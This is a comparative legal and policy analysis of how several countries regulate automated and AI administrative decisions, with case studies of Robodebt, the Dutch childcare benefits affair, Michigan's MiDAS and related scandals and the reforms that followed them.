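These rules reflect older ideas about what makes an official decision legitimate. Swedish law gives people wide access to their own files and an easy route to court, whoever made the decision. German lawyers start from the formal administrative act and the statute behind it. Ludwigs and Velling quote a description of the federal procedure act as the administration's constitution. Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for what they do, which raises the question of who answers for software.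 France gave people a right to see administrative documents in 1978 and later extended it to algorithms. *Individuals' Access to Information in the Automated State*, a doctoral project at Umeå University, traces the French, Swedish and German rules on explaining automated decisions to each country's legal culture. British and American law rely more on fair hearings and judges.

### General permission in Sweden and Austria

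Sweden has the shortest rule. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one officer can make a decision, several can make it together, or it can "be made automatically". The Swedish government's English translation, *The Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), contains no exception for discretionary decisions or for AI.

Automated decisions carry the same safeguards as any other decision. Before deciding, the authority must normally show the person affected the material it relies on and let her comment. It must give reasons that name the provisions it applied and the circumstances that decided the matter. She then has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court, and the authority must change the decision itself if it is obviously wrong and easy to fix. She doesn't have to prove that a machine was involved, but the act doesn't entitle her to be told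 if one was. The act also still requires a record of which person took each written decision, even though no person takes an automated one.

Section 28 covers social assistance, but not municipal matters that courts review only for legality. Swedish towns still doubted that they could leave social assistance decisions to software, because the Local Government Act provided only for delegating a committee's decisions to people. Parliament amended that act in 2022 so that municipal committees can authorise automated decisions too.

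Austria joined this group in September 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that until then a human had to approve every administrative decision. The new section 18a of the general procedure act lets authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI. The three governing parties voted for it, and the Greens and the right-wing FPÖ voted against. The government gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The same law allows "no-stop procedures", in which an authority grants something without an application. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), these are modelled on the family allowance and the employee tax assessment, which Austrians can already get without applying.

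In Austria, an official looks at an automated decision only if the person affected asks within two weeks. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, supports the idea behind the law but calls this arrangement "human on request". Someone in hospital for those two weeks could easily miss the deadline. In its consultation response, *AVG KI in der Verwaltung*, the digital rights group epicenter.works welcomes a clear legal basis but complains that Austria has no independent supervisor for AI in administration.

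### A specific law and no discretion in Germany and South Korea

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act dates from 2017 and sets two conditions for automating a decision. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must allow the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment exists only where courts largely leave the judgement to the authority, such as in marking an exam. A vague word like "reliable" in a licensing law doesn't normally create one, because a court can decide for itself whether somebody is reliable.

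The state treaty on the broadcasting fee, which nearly every German household pays, shows how the system is meant to work. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a single sentence, lets broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically when the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

Section 35a doesn't cover tax or social security, which have their own procedural codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In the two fields that produce the most decisions, Germany is therefore much less strict than its reputation suggests.

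In Germany, an authority that automates a decision must take account of relevant facts that the person has stated and that the automatic process would otherwise miss. But the procedure act also lets the authority skip the hearing, and leave out the reasons where the circumstances don't require them. Swedish law makes no such exceptions for automated decisions.

The federal parliament amended the procedure act in July 2026, but the changes listed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) do not affect section 35a. German states have their own procedure acts, which their authorities apply even when carrying out most federal laws. In Bavaria, the bill in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026) omits both federal conditions. It provides that an administrative act can be issued "entirely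 by automatic means" and permits the use of AI in procedures unless other rules forbid it.

The state parliament has since passed the law, and the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that it covers discretionary decisions in all fields. The minister responsible named subsidies, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as sensible places to start. People can still go to court. Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 5 Digitalisierung von Staat und Verwaltung* also requires authorities to check fully automated systems regularly and to provide suitable controls and legal protection whenever they use AI, though it doesn't specify them.

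Bavaria's association of administrative judges, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen, had objected to the plan. In *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), it doubts that an AI based on probabilities can weigh up an individual case and supply the reasons that the law requires. When a German court reviews a discretionary decision, it examines whether the authority's considerations stayed within the purpose of the law, not whether the court would have decided differently. The court can't do this if nobody knows how the AI reached its result.

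The minister told critics in parliament that courts also overturn decisions made by people. They do, but an official can tell the judge what she took into account. A language model can also produce a fluent list of considerations, but the list may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The judges' objection would be weaker if the authority first wrote down how it weighs the relevant factors and used the model only to apply that weighting.

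South Korea's rule closely resembles Germany's. Article 20 of its General Act on Public Administration, from 2021, lets agencies make decisions with fully automated systems, expressly including AI, if another act provides for it and the decision involves no discretion. Korea's data protection law gives people a right to refuse some automated decisions and to ask for an explanation, but exempts decisions made under Article 20. That law therefore gives people a weaker right to an explanation from an agency than from a bank, and they have to rely on agencies' general duty to give reasons.

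### Finland's rules written in advance

Finland changed its law because its institutions had found the existing practice unlawful or doubtful. The parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which reviews bills in place of a constitutional court, objected in 2018 and 2019 to proposals for automated decisions in particular fields. The constitution requires a basis in law for every use of public power, guarantees good administration and makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. The committee asked how officials could be responsible for decisions that none of them had made, and called for general legislation. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman also found that the tax administration lacked an adequate legal basis for the many automated decisions it was already making.

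The Finnish government responded with a bill, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*. Its stated purpose was to make automated decisions possible and to provide the legal basis that EU data protection law requires. The resulting rules have applied since May 2023. A draft of the central provision, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, refers to decisions that are based on "processing rules set in advance" and that no natural person reviews or approves. The matter must not contain anything that needs case-by-case assessment, unless an official has already made that assessment.

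This prevents a machine-learning model from making the decision, because nobody wrote its rules. Such a model could still help an agency sort its mail or select files for an official. A Finnish authority must also document and test the rules and formally decide to put the system into use. It must name the officials responsible for the system, which was the committee's main concern.

The authority must tell a person that the decision was automatic. If the decision goes against her, the authority must review it for free when she asks. An authority that cannot offer this review cannot automate refusals, but it can still automate decisions that give applicants everything they asked for.

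### France's duty to explain

French law focuses more on whether the administration can explain an algorithm than on whether the algorithm makes the decision. Under a 2016 law on digital rights, an authority that relies on an algorithm for a decision must state this in the decision. On request, the authority must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and how it weighted the factors in the person's case. These duties apply even if an official made the final decision, so they cover levels 2 and 3, where most new AI systems operate.

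In 2018 parliament went further and let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council upheld this that June, with conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it treated the person. It cannot rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it must keep secret, or on one that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An official must decide any administrative appeal.

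The ruling is slightly narrower than the ban on self-learning algorithms that commentators often describe. Most models, including the large language models that governments now buy, stop learning before an agency starts to use them. An agency that tests and approves each new version arguably keeps the control that the Council requires. The requirement to explain in detail how such a model treated an individual applicant is much harder to meet, so it will probably be the bigger obstacle.

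### What European law adds

All EU countries must also follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and most administrations use this exception. The explanatory notes to the Bavarian bill cite it, although the bill's one-sentence permission doesn't obviously contain the safeguards.

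In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan because of SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

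If the reasoning in the SCHUFA case also applies inside a public authority, a level 2 system could be making automated decisions in the legal sense. Kazakhstan's draft disability decisions, for example, might fall under Article 22 in an EU country if examiners accepted nearly all of them. This is not certain, because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, but the possibility gives European agencies a good reason to record how often their officials depart from the software's advice.

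The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that people are entitled to learn which of their data an automated decision used and how. Handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against the person's right to the information.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and build in logs. Public bodies must register their use of the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee it. People affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses the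 Act lists as high-risk, including benefits assessments, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A more lasting gap is that the act doesn't count software as AI if people wrote all of its rules. It will therefore not apply to most of the programs that now decide tax and benefits cases without an official, however many mistakes they make. The act also doesn't authorise automation, so an agency that meets every duty in it still needs a national law that lets it automate.

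### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the GDPR's approach to automated decisions. Organisations may now make such decisions in most cases, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. These rules have been in force since February 2026. They apply to decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that means.

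A British council can't rely on the data act alone. It also needs the power to decide by machine under the relevant law, such as that on licences or housing. Parliament granted this power for social security in a 1998 act, which allows benefit decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This wording avoids Finland's constitutional problem, but it doesn't specify how the officer should check the computer.

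Australia has no general rule on automated decisions, but many of its laws allow them. Its social security and migration acts, for example, let the responsible department use computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the department's or minister's own. After Robodebt, the unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, the government consulted on a common framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, agencies must describe in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate.

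A 2018 Australian case shows that when no statute provides for automated decisions, the citizen can bear the loss instead of the agency. The tax office had sent a man called Pintarich a letter, produced from a computer template, that appeared to waive most of the interest on his debt. He borrowed money and paid the sum it named, but the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of three federal judges agreed that it could, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had made up his mind to waive anything.

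The US Constitution requires due process before the government deprives someone of property, which can include a benefit or a licence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would put on the government. The test suits automation because an agency can measure its software's error rate. But the protection is strongest for people who already have the benefit or licence. A first-time applicant may have no protected interest, especially if the law leaves officials free to refuse.

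Federal agencies must also follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For high-impact AI, they must test the system beforehand, write an impact assessment (as Canada already required), monitor results, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. It doesn't apply to the states, which administer most licences and much of the welfare system.

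### One refused licence in five countries

Suppose an AI system refuses a woman a licence to open a small bar. It might refuse because she hasn't supplied a required certificate, which is a matter of fact, or because a learned model rated her unsuitable based on her record and accounts. Licensing laws often contain both kinds of condition. Germany's licensing law requires a certificate of instruction in food law and a "reliable" applicant, although several German states now require only a notification.

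| Country | Refused for a missing certificate | Refused as unsuitable by a learned model | Who must explain | How she can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Unlawful unless a specific law allows it; probably lawful in Bavaria | The same, with more doubt about Bavaria | Licensing authority | Objection within a month, or directly to an administrative court in some states |
| Sweden | Lawful if the municipal committee has authorised it | Possibly lawful, but open to challenge under the GDPR | Municipality | Appeal to an administrative court within three weeks |
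| Finland | Lawful if she can get a free review | Unlawful | Licensing authority, which must also disclose the automation | Review by the authority, then an administrative court |
| South Korea | Lawful only if another act allows it | Unlawful if the judgement involves discretion | Licensing agency | Objection within 30 days, or an administrative appeal or lawsuit within 90 |
| United Kingdom (England) | Software could return an incomplete application | Unlawful, because a contested refusal needs a hearing | Council | Appeal to a magistrates' court within 21 days |

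In every country the public authority has to explain the refusal itself and can't send her to the software supplier. The law is less clear about what counts as an explanation. A Swedish municipality must state the circumstances that decided the matter, so a letter saying that she scored 31 out of 100 wouldn't be enough. It would have to say, for example, that she owed two years of unpaid tax. If the municipality can't get that information from the model, it can't lawfully send the refusal.

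Under German law, the judgement about the applicant's character may not be the main obstacle to automating the refusal. Courts can fully review whether somebody is reliable, so that judgement may involve no margin of assessment in the strict sense. Outside Bavaria, the automated refusal isn't allowed because no provision in the licensing law permits full automation. A German authority also couldn't use its freedom to leave out reasons, since an EU directive on services requires full reasons whenever an authority refuses a business this kind of permission.

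England gives an applicant for an alcohol licence the best protection before the decision. If nobody objects to a valid application, the council has to grant it. If the police or the neighbours object, councillors must normally hold a hearing, where the applicant can answer them in person. A council could therefore let software grant valid applications that nobody opposes, but not refuse contested ones.

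If she applies through a company, the GDPR's right concerning automated decisions probably won't help her, because it protects only people. The AI Act wouldn't help much either, since ordinary business licences aren't on its list of high-risk uses. She would depend on administrative law, most of which predates the software.

Deadlines may matter more to her than any of these doctrines, because every month without a licence costs her rent. A German government bill from September 2026, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, would let people file objections to administrative decisions by simple electronic means. The reform is modest, but people shouldn't have to send a registered letter to contest a refusal that was issued in a second. The government expects the change to save citizens about 12,000 hours and €2.8 million a year.

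### Does strict law slow adoption?

There is some evidence that legal restrictions slow the adoption of AI. The OECD found that governments adopt it more slowly where requirements for privacy, transparency and representation are higher, though it also lists old systems and missing skills as factors. Swedish municipalities held back partly because they doubted their legal powers. Finnish law prevents learned models from deciding cases, and Bavaria dropped the federal conditions, evidently because its government thought they were holding it back.

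For high-volume decisions with fixed rules, the claim is much weaker. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) found that automation had given people faster decisions without raising administrative costs. Three agencies, for social insurance, tax and transport, made 80% of the automated decisions, and none of them used AI. Much of this automation was older than section 28, so the law mostly confirmed what agencies were already doing. Although the law allowed them to use any technology, they did not quickly adopt machine-learning models.

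Clear authority has also made automation possible or kept it going. Finland's tax administration needed the 2023 law to give its existing system a secure legal basis. South Korea amended its law on imported food in 2023, and its food ministry now lets software clear low-risk shipments. In both countries the strict rule gave agencies a procedure, because a ministry that wanted to automate could ask parliament for the missing provision. A year or two of legislation is short compared with the decades some governments have spent replacing old computers.

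A vague permission can itself cause delays. The group epicenter.works argues in *AVG* that because Austria's parliament didn't exclude sensitive fields such as asylum and social assistance, every regulation that opens a new field to automation will provoke a dispute about fundamental rights, causing the delays that the reform was supposed to end. The group has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because an official who might lose in court has a reason to wait.

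States without a general rule on automated decisions vary in how much they automate. The general administrative codes of Denmark and the Netherlands have no equivalent of section 28, yet both countries automate on a large scale. Estonia based its automated unemployment decisions on provisions specific to that field. The UAE exempts public authorities from its right to object to automated decisions, but its new AI agents still seem only to assist, so a lack of legal limits is evidently not enough to make a state delegate decisions. Without a rule, agencies mostly decide for themselves how cautious to be, or, as in Australia, a court takes up the question years later.

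The one relevant comparative study doesn't settle the question. *The Role of Regulatory Frameworks in Shaping E-Governance* (Jordanoski, 2025) compares eight countries and finds that those with mature digital laws (Belgium, Estonia and Singapore) also have the best digital government. But its measure of maturity includes whether the systems work and whether people use them, so the finding is partly true by definition. The study also omits laws for particular fields, such as social protection, and administrative procedure law, which contains the main Swedish, German and Finnish rules on automated decisions.

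The law therefore seems to affect what kind of decisions a state automates more than how many. Rules against automating discretionary decisions or using learned models hardly affect a tax office that works from complete registers, but they matter a great deal for building permits, subsidies and disability benefits, where language models could do work that older software can't.

Comparing Bavaria with neighbouring Baden-Württemberg is now an unusually good test of whether the stricter rule on automated decisions holds back automation. Both states are rich, have similar authorities and apply the same federal laws, but only Baden-Württemberg has kept the stricter rule. If Bavarian authorities are issuing many more simple building permits by software in 2028, the rule was probably a real obstacle, while similar numbers in both states would mean that the obstacle was something else.

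## What oversight followed when earlier automation failed?

Many rules on automated decisions followed a scandal. Government agencies wrongly claimed money from about half a million people in three cases: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and the use of a fraud-detection system in Michigan. Outsiders had to stop all three, and the governments have since carried out only some of the reforms they promised. None of the systems used a language model, but the same kinds of agency are now starting to use AI agents.

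### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia works out most working-age benefits by the fortnight, so a person who earns more in one fortnight receives less benefit for it. In July 2015 the government introduced an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment on the victims' first settlement, explains how it worked:

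1. Software took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures.
4. If the person sent too little proof, or none, it treated the average as real income and issued a debt.
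5. The government then collected the money, sometimes through private debt collectors or by taking a tax refund.

In a hypothetical case, a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns $1,600 (in Australian dollars, like all the Robodebt figures) in each of those 13 fortnights, reports it correctly, and claims benefit only when she has no work. The full benefit in this example is $550, the first $100 of income doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, which slightly simplifies the real income test.

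| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a fortnight with shifts | $1,600 | $800 |
| Income in a fortnight without shifts | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due in a fortnight without shifts | $550 | $200 |
| Benefit paid in a fortnight without shifts | $550 | $550 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

She reported everything correctly at the time and owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $4,550. To clear herself, she has to find old payslips. The scheme went back as far as 2010–11, so the employer that issued them may no longer exist.

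Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later public inquiry and found that almost nobody on these benefits had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. He explains on the site Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a false debt because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

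By November 2019 the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Many told the court of hardship and of their shame at being treated as cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe.

### How Robodebt survived for four years

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the inquiry's finding that lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

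By the end of 2016, false debts had caused a public outcry, and in January 2017 the federal ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) lists problems with usability, transparency, testing and planning. But the ombudsman accepted that the scheme was lawful, and the department restarted it after a pause.

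Nine years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

The tribunal that heard benefit appeals did better than the ombudsman. By the end of May 2017 it had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The tribunal did not routinely publish these decisions, so other people with false debts were unlikely to hear of them.

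In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser concluded that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Two months later the government conceded a test case. It later canceled the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid $112 million to settle a class action.

When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. After the government lost the 2022 election, the new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, which the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Accountability and justice* had called for. The inquiry released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been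 recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the old settlement and approved another $475 million in compensation.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who lost money to an averaged debt can generally take a flat $1,750 without evidence, or try to prove a larger loss. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

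The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to add the cancelled debts to the settlements, which is misleading because nobody validly owed those debts. The two settlements total about $660 million, including legal and administrative costs. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

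The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance in advance for part of their childcare costs. From 2013, a machine-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. A foreign nationality could raise the score, and the officials did not know why a particular family had scored highly. This was level 2 on the five-level scale because an official still made the decision.

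Most of the financial damage came after the model had selected a family. The administration stopped the allowance and asked for years of paperwork. If a parent couldn't produce a document or had underpaid her own share, it could demand the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had received €12,000 but left €300 of her own share unpaid could owe all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from paying in instalments. Some were suspected only because they used the same childminding agency as other suspects.

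The compensation scheme covers mistreatment from 2005 to 2019, though enforcement became harsher after a case of organised benefit fraud in 2013. The courts didn't help for most of that time, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families, and one of the tax administration's lawyers had given similar advice, but managers did not follow it.

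Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding information, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published their findings. A parliamentary committee released its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

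Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000, each of whom receives at least €30,000, and expected costs have risen above €9 billion. Child protection services placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, but researchers can't say how often the debts were the cause.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

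Michigan made a version of Robodebt's averaging mistake almost two years before Australia did. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a rule-based system for detecting fraud. Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers reported them quarterly, and the software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. If the result differed from what a claimant had reported, the software put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account. Many people had found work by then and no longer checked the account. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat the missing reply as fraud.

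The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a demand for $5,000 plus interest. The agency could take this money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Software alone had made about 40,000 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the rest, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 accusations of fraud were unsupported, although some of the accused may have been overpaid by mistake. The review shows that an official's involvement is weak protection if she starts from a case the software has already marked as fraud. It doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may also have differed.

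Lawyers and students at a University of Michigan legal clinic noticed the pattern among their clients. A trade union and several claimants sued in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases by itself. The state auditor and local reporters then documented the failures, and the agency refunded about $21 million. Michigan's Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that the victims could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay another $20 million.

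### Two court cases about linked data

The Dutch system SyRI linked work, benefits, tax, housing and other records to flag people for possible fraud. Authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Privacy groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was accurate or discriminatory. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The groups did not have to prove that it had wrongly accused any particular person, so the court could act before anyone had documented large-scale harm.

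In the Indian state of Telangana, people lost their food rations long before a court intervened. The state cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, typically without notice. During this period it introduced Samagra Vedika, a system that links records on vehicles, property and other matters to find households too well off for benefits. According to a Reporters' Collective investigation published by Al Jazeera in 2024, the system confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner with a similar name, and the family lost its subsidised food.

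In April 2022, in response to an activist's petition, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations. After re-examining about 206,000 requests, officials reported that at least 15,000 households, or 7.5%, had wrongly lost their cards. The true number is probably higher, because many poor families would not have known that they could make a request. Restoring a card also doesn't make up for the years of rations a family missed.

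Telangana had some oversight, because India has a powerful Supreme Court and an active press. But a family that needs rice this month can't wait for a constitutional case. Australians, by contrast, could appeal individually to a tribunal, and lawyers were willing to bring a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis.

### What changed afterwards

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, mostly about ordinary administration, such as how departments handle legal advice. Two deal mainly with automated decisions. The first asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The second asks it to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

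The government has changed its budget procedures and its rules for dealing with the ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Both changes should make the deceptions of 2015 and 2017 harder to repeat. Work on a legal framework for automated decision-making has moved much more slowly. Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* reports that the government agreed in 2023 to consider one. A public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government still planned to develop the framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

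Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, then tried to write the framework herself. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the delay is harming vulnerable people. The bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, but such bills rarely pass without the government's support. In December 2024, parliament did pass a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, but delayed its start by two years, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains.

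Some scrutiny now comes earlier, while a bill is before parliament. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal bills, warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets software make discretionary decisions. That question might have exposed Robodebt if its designers had sought legislation, but they avoided doing so.

Meanwhile, a second Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling benefits unlawfully. The framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or refuse work. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over certain cancellations, but nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling benefits automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the cancellations in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. According to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*,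 1,009 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* adds that the employment department had never developed a safeguard that the legislation required.

Australia handled this failure better than Robodebt. Department staff told the ombudsman's office about the possible illegality in November 2024, the ombudsman identified the legal fault, and the number of people harmed was far smaller. But repairs have been slow. In August 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Announcements* still listed work to return the framework "to lawful administration". *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe automated penalties were about to resume in October, although welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the problems.

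The Netherlands changed the rule that had done the most damage, so officials can now scale a repayment to what is missing and take hardship into account. The government also set up a public algorithm register and gave the data protection authority a role in coordinating algorithm supervision. But it hasn't yet replaced the childcare allowance. A plan to make childcare almost free for working parents and pay providers directly has been delayed from 2025 to 2029.

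The affair also led people to examine other Dutch systems more closely. In 2023 journalists reported that the student finance agency's fraud checks fell disproportionately on students with a migrant background. The government apologised and in 2024 promised about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. The agency had used the risk profile for these checks since 2012 and kept using it for more than two years after a government resigned over a similar problem.

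### Did automation slow down?

None of the three governments gave up automated administration. Michigan still uses software to look for suspicious claims but no longer lets it establish fraud alone. Its legislature also cut the penalty for a first offence to the amount of the overpayment. Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that automated decisions are spreading in Australian aged care and disability support. The Dutch tax administration did not go back to assessing millions of returns by hand.

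Data linking continued after SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that lets certain partnerships of public bodies pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics call it "Super SyRI", though it contains safeguards that the old law lacked.

The scandals seem to have affected what governments let software do more than how much they automate. A minister in these places would now find it hard to defend a program that accuses people of fraud without an official's involvement, but could still defend one that grants simple claims. This judgement rests on a few cases because none of the three governments publishes a count of automated decisions that would show a slowdown.

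### Was the technology to blame?

Defenders of automation can fairly object that policy and management caused these failures. A clerk could have made the averaging error by hand. Australian ministers wanted savings, officials concealed legal problems, and the Dutch courts let the tax administration reclaim a year's allowance over a small shortfall. The Royal Commission's recommendations support this view, since most of them would make sense in an office without computers.

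But automation made the harm much larger. Australian staff used to look into about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, often by asking the employer. In late 2016 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. An official who phoned an employer could have learned that a worker had no shifts in March, but the automated process had no step for asking.

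If management was mostly at fault, better AI is only a partial remedy. A current AI agent could probably have read the payslips, requested the missing ones and avoided averaging. But it would not have saved the Dutch parents from the repayment rule, because it would have applied the law as the courts then understood it. And officials willing to mislead an ombudsman could also withhold an agent's logs.

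### Where courts and reporters are weak

At least one important check failed in each of the three scandals. Australia's ombudsman accepted an unlawful scheme, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld a ruinous rule, and Michigan's staff confirmed thousands of false accusations. Other institutions made up for these failures because they could obtain documents, publish them or make the government pay. Even so, Robodebt continued for more than two years after the tribunal began rejecting its debts. A country with a single complaints office would have no other check if officials misled that office.

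Where independent institutions are weak, a government has to rely more on its own monitoring. The UAE's control tower might have detected Michigan's error if someone had set it to flag unanswered questionnaires. An authoritarian ruler who learns of a mistake can correct it faster than Australia did, because he can order refunds within days, but his subordinates may not dare to tell him. Residents can petition him. A petition may resolve a problem with one family's permit, but it is less likely to reveal that the same fault affects 40,000 others.

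Foreign lenders can provide some scrutiny. The World Bank has helped finance a Jordanian cash programme that uses a formula to rank poor households. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the formula left out people in need. A lender can require an appeals procedure as a condition of a loan, but it can't use this leverage with the Gulf states, which don't need the money.

There is little evidence that any of these substitutes has produced refunds and disclosure on the scale that followed Robodebt. Without the tribunal rulings, lawsuits and published documents, Robodebt might still look like a successful savings programme.

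### Can states learn from each other's failures?

Finland and Canada adopted safeguards for automation without first having a disaster like Australia's Robodebt. Finland wrote its rules after a parliamentary committee raised constitutional objections, and Canada made impact assessments compulsory in 2019. Both already had institutions that could make a ministry take a warning seriously.

Australia also had a warning, because three months before it launched Robodebt, claimants in Michigan had gone to court over a system with much the same flaw. Michigan had completed its review by 2017, but Robodebt ran for another two years.

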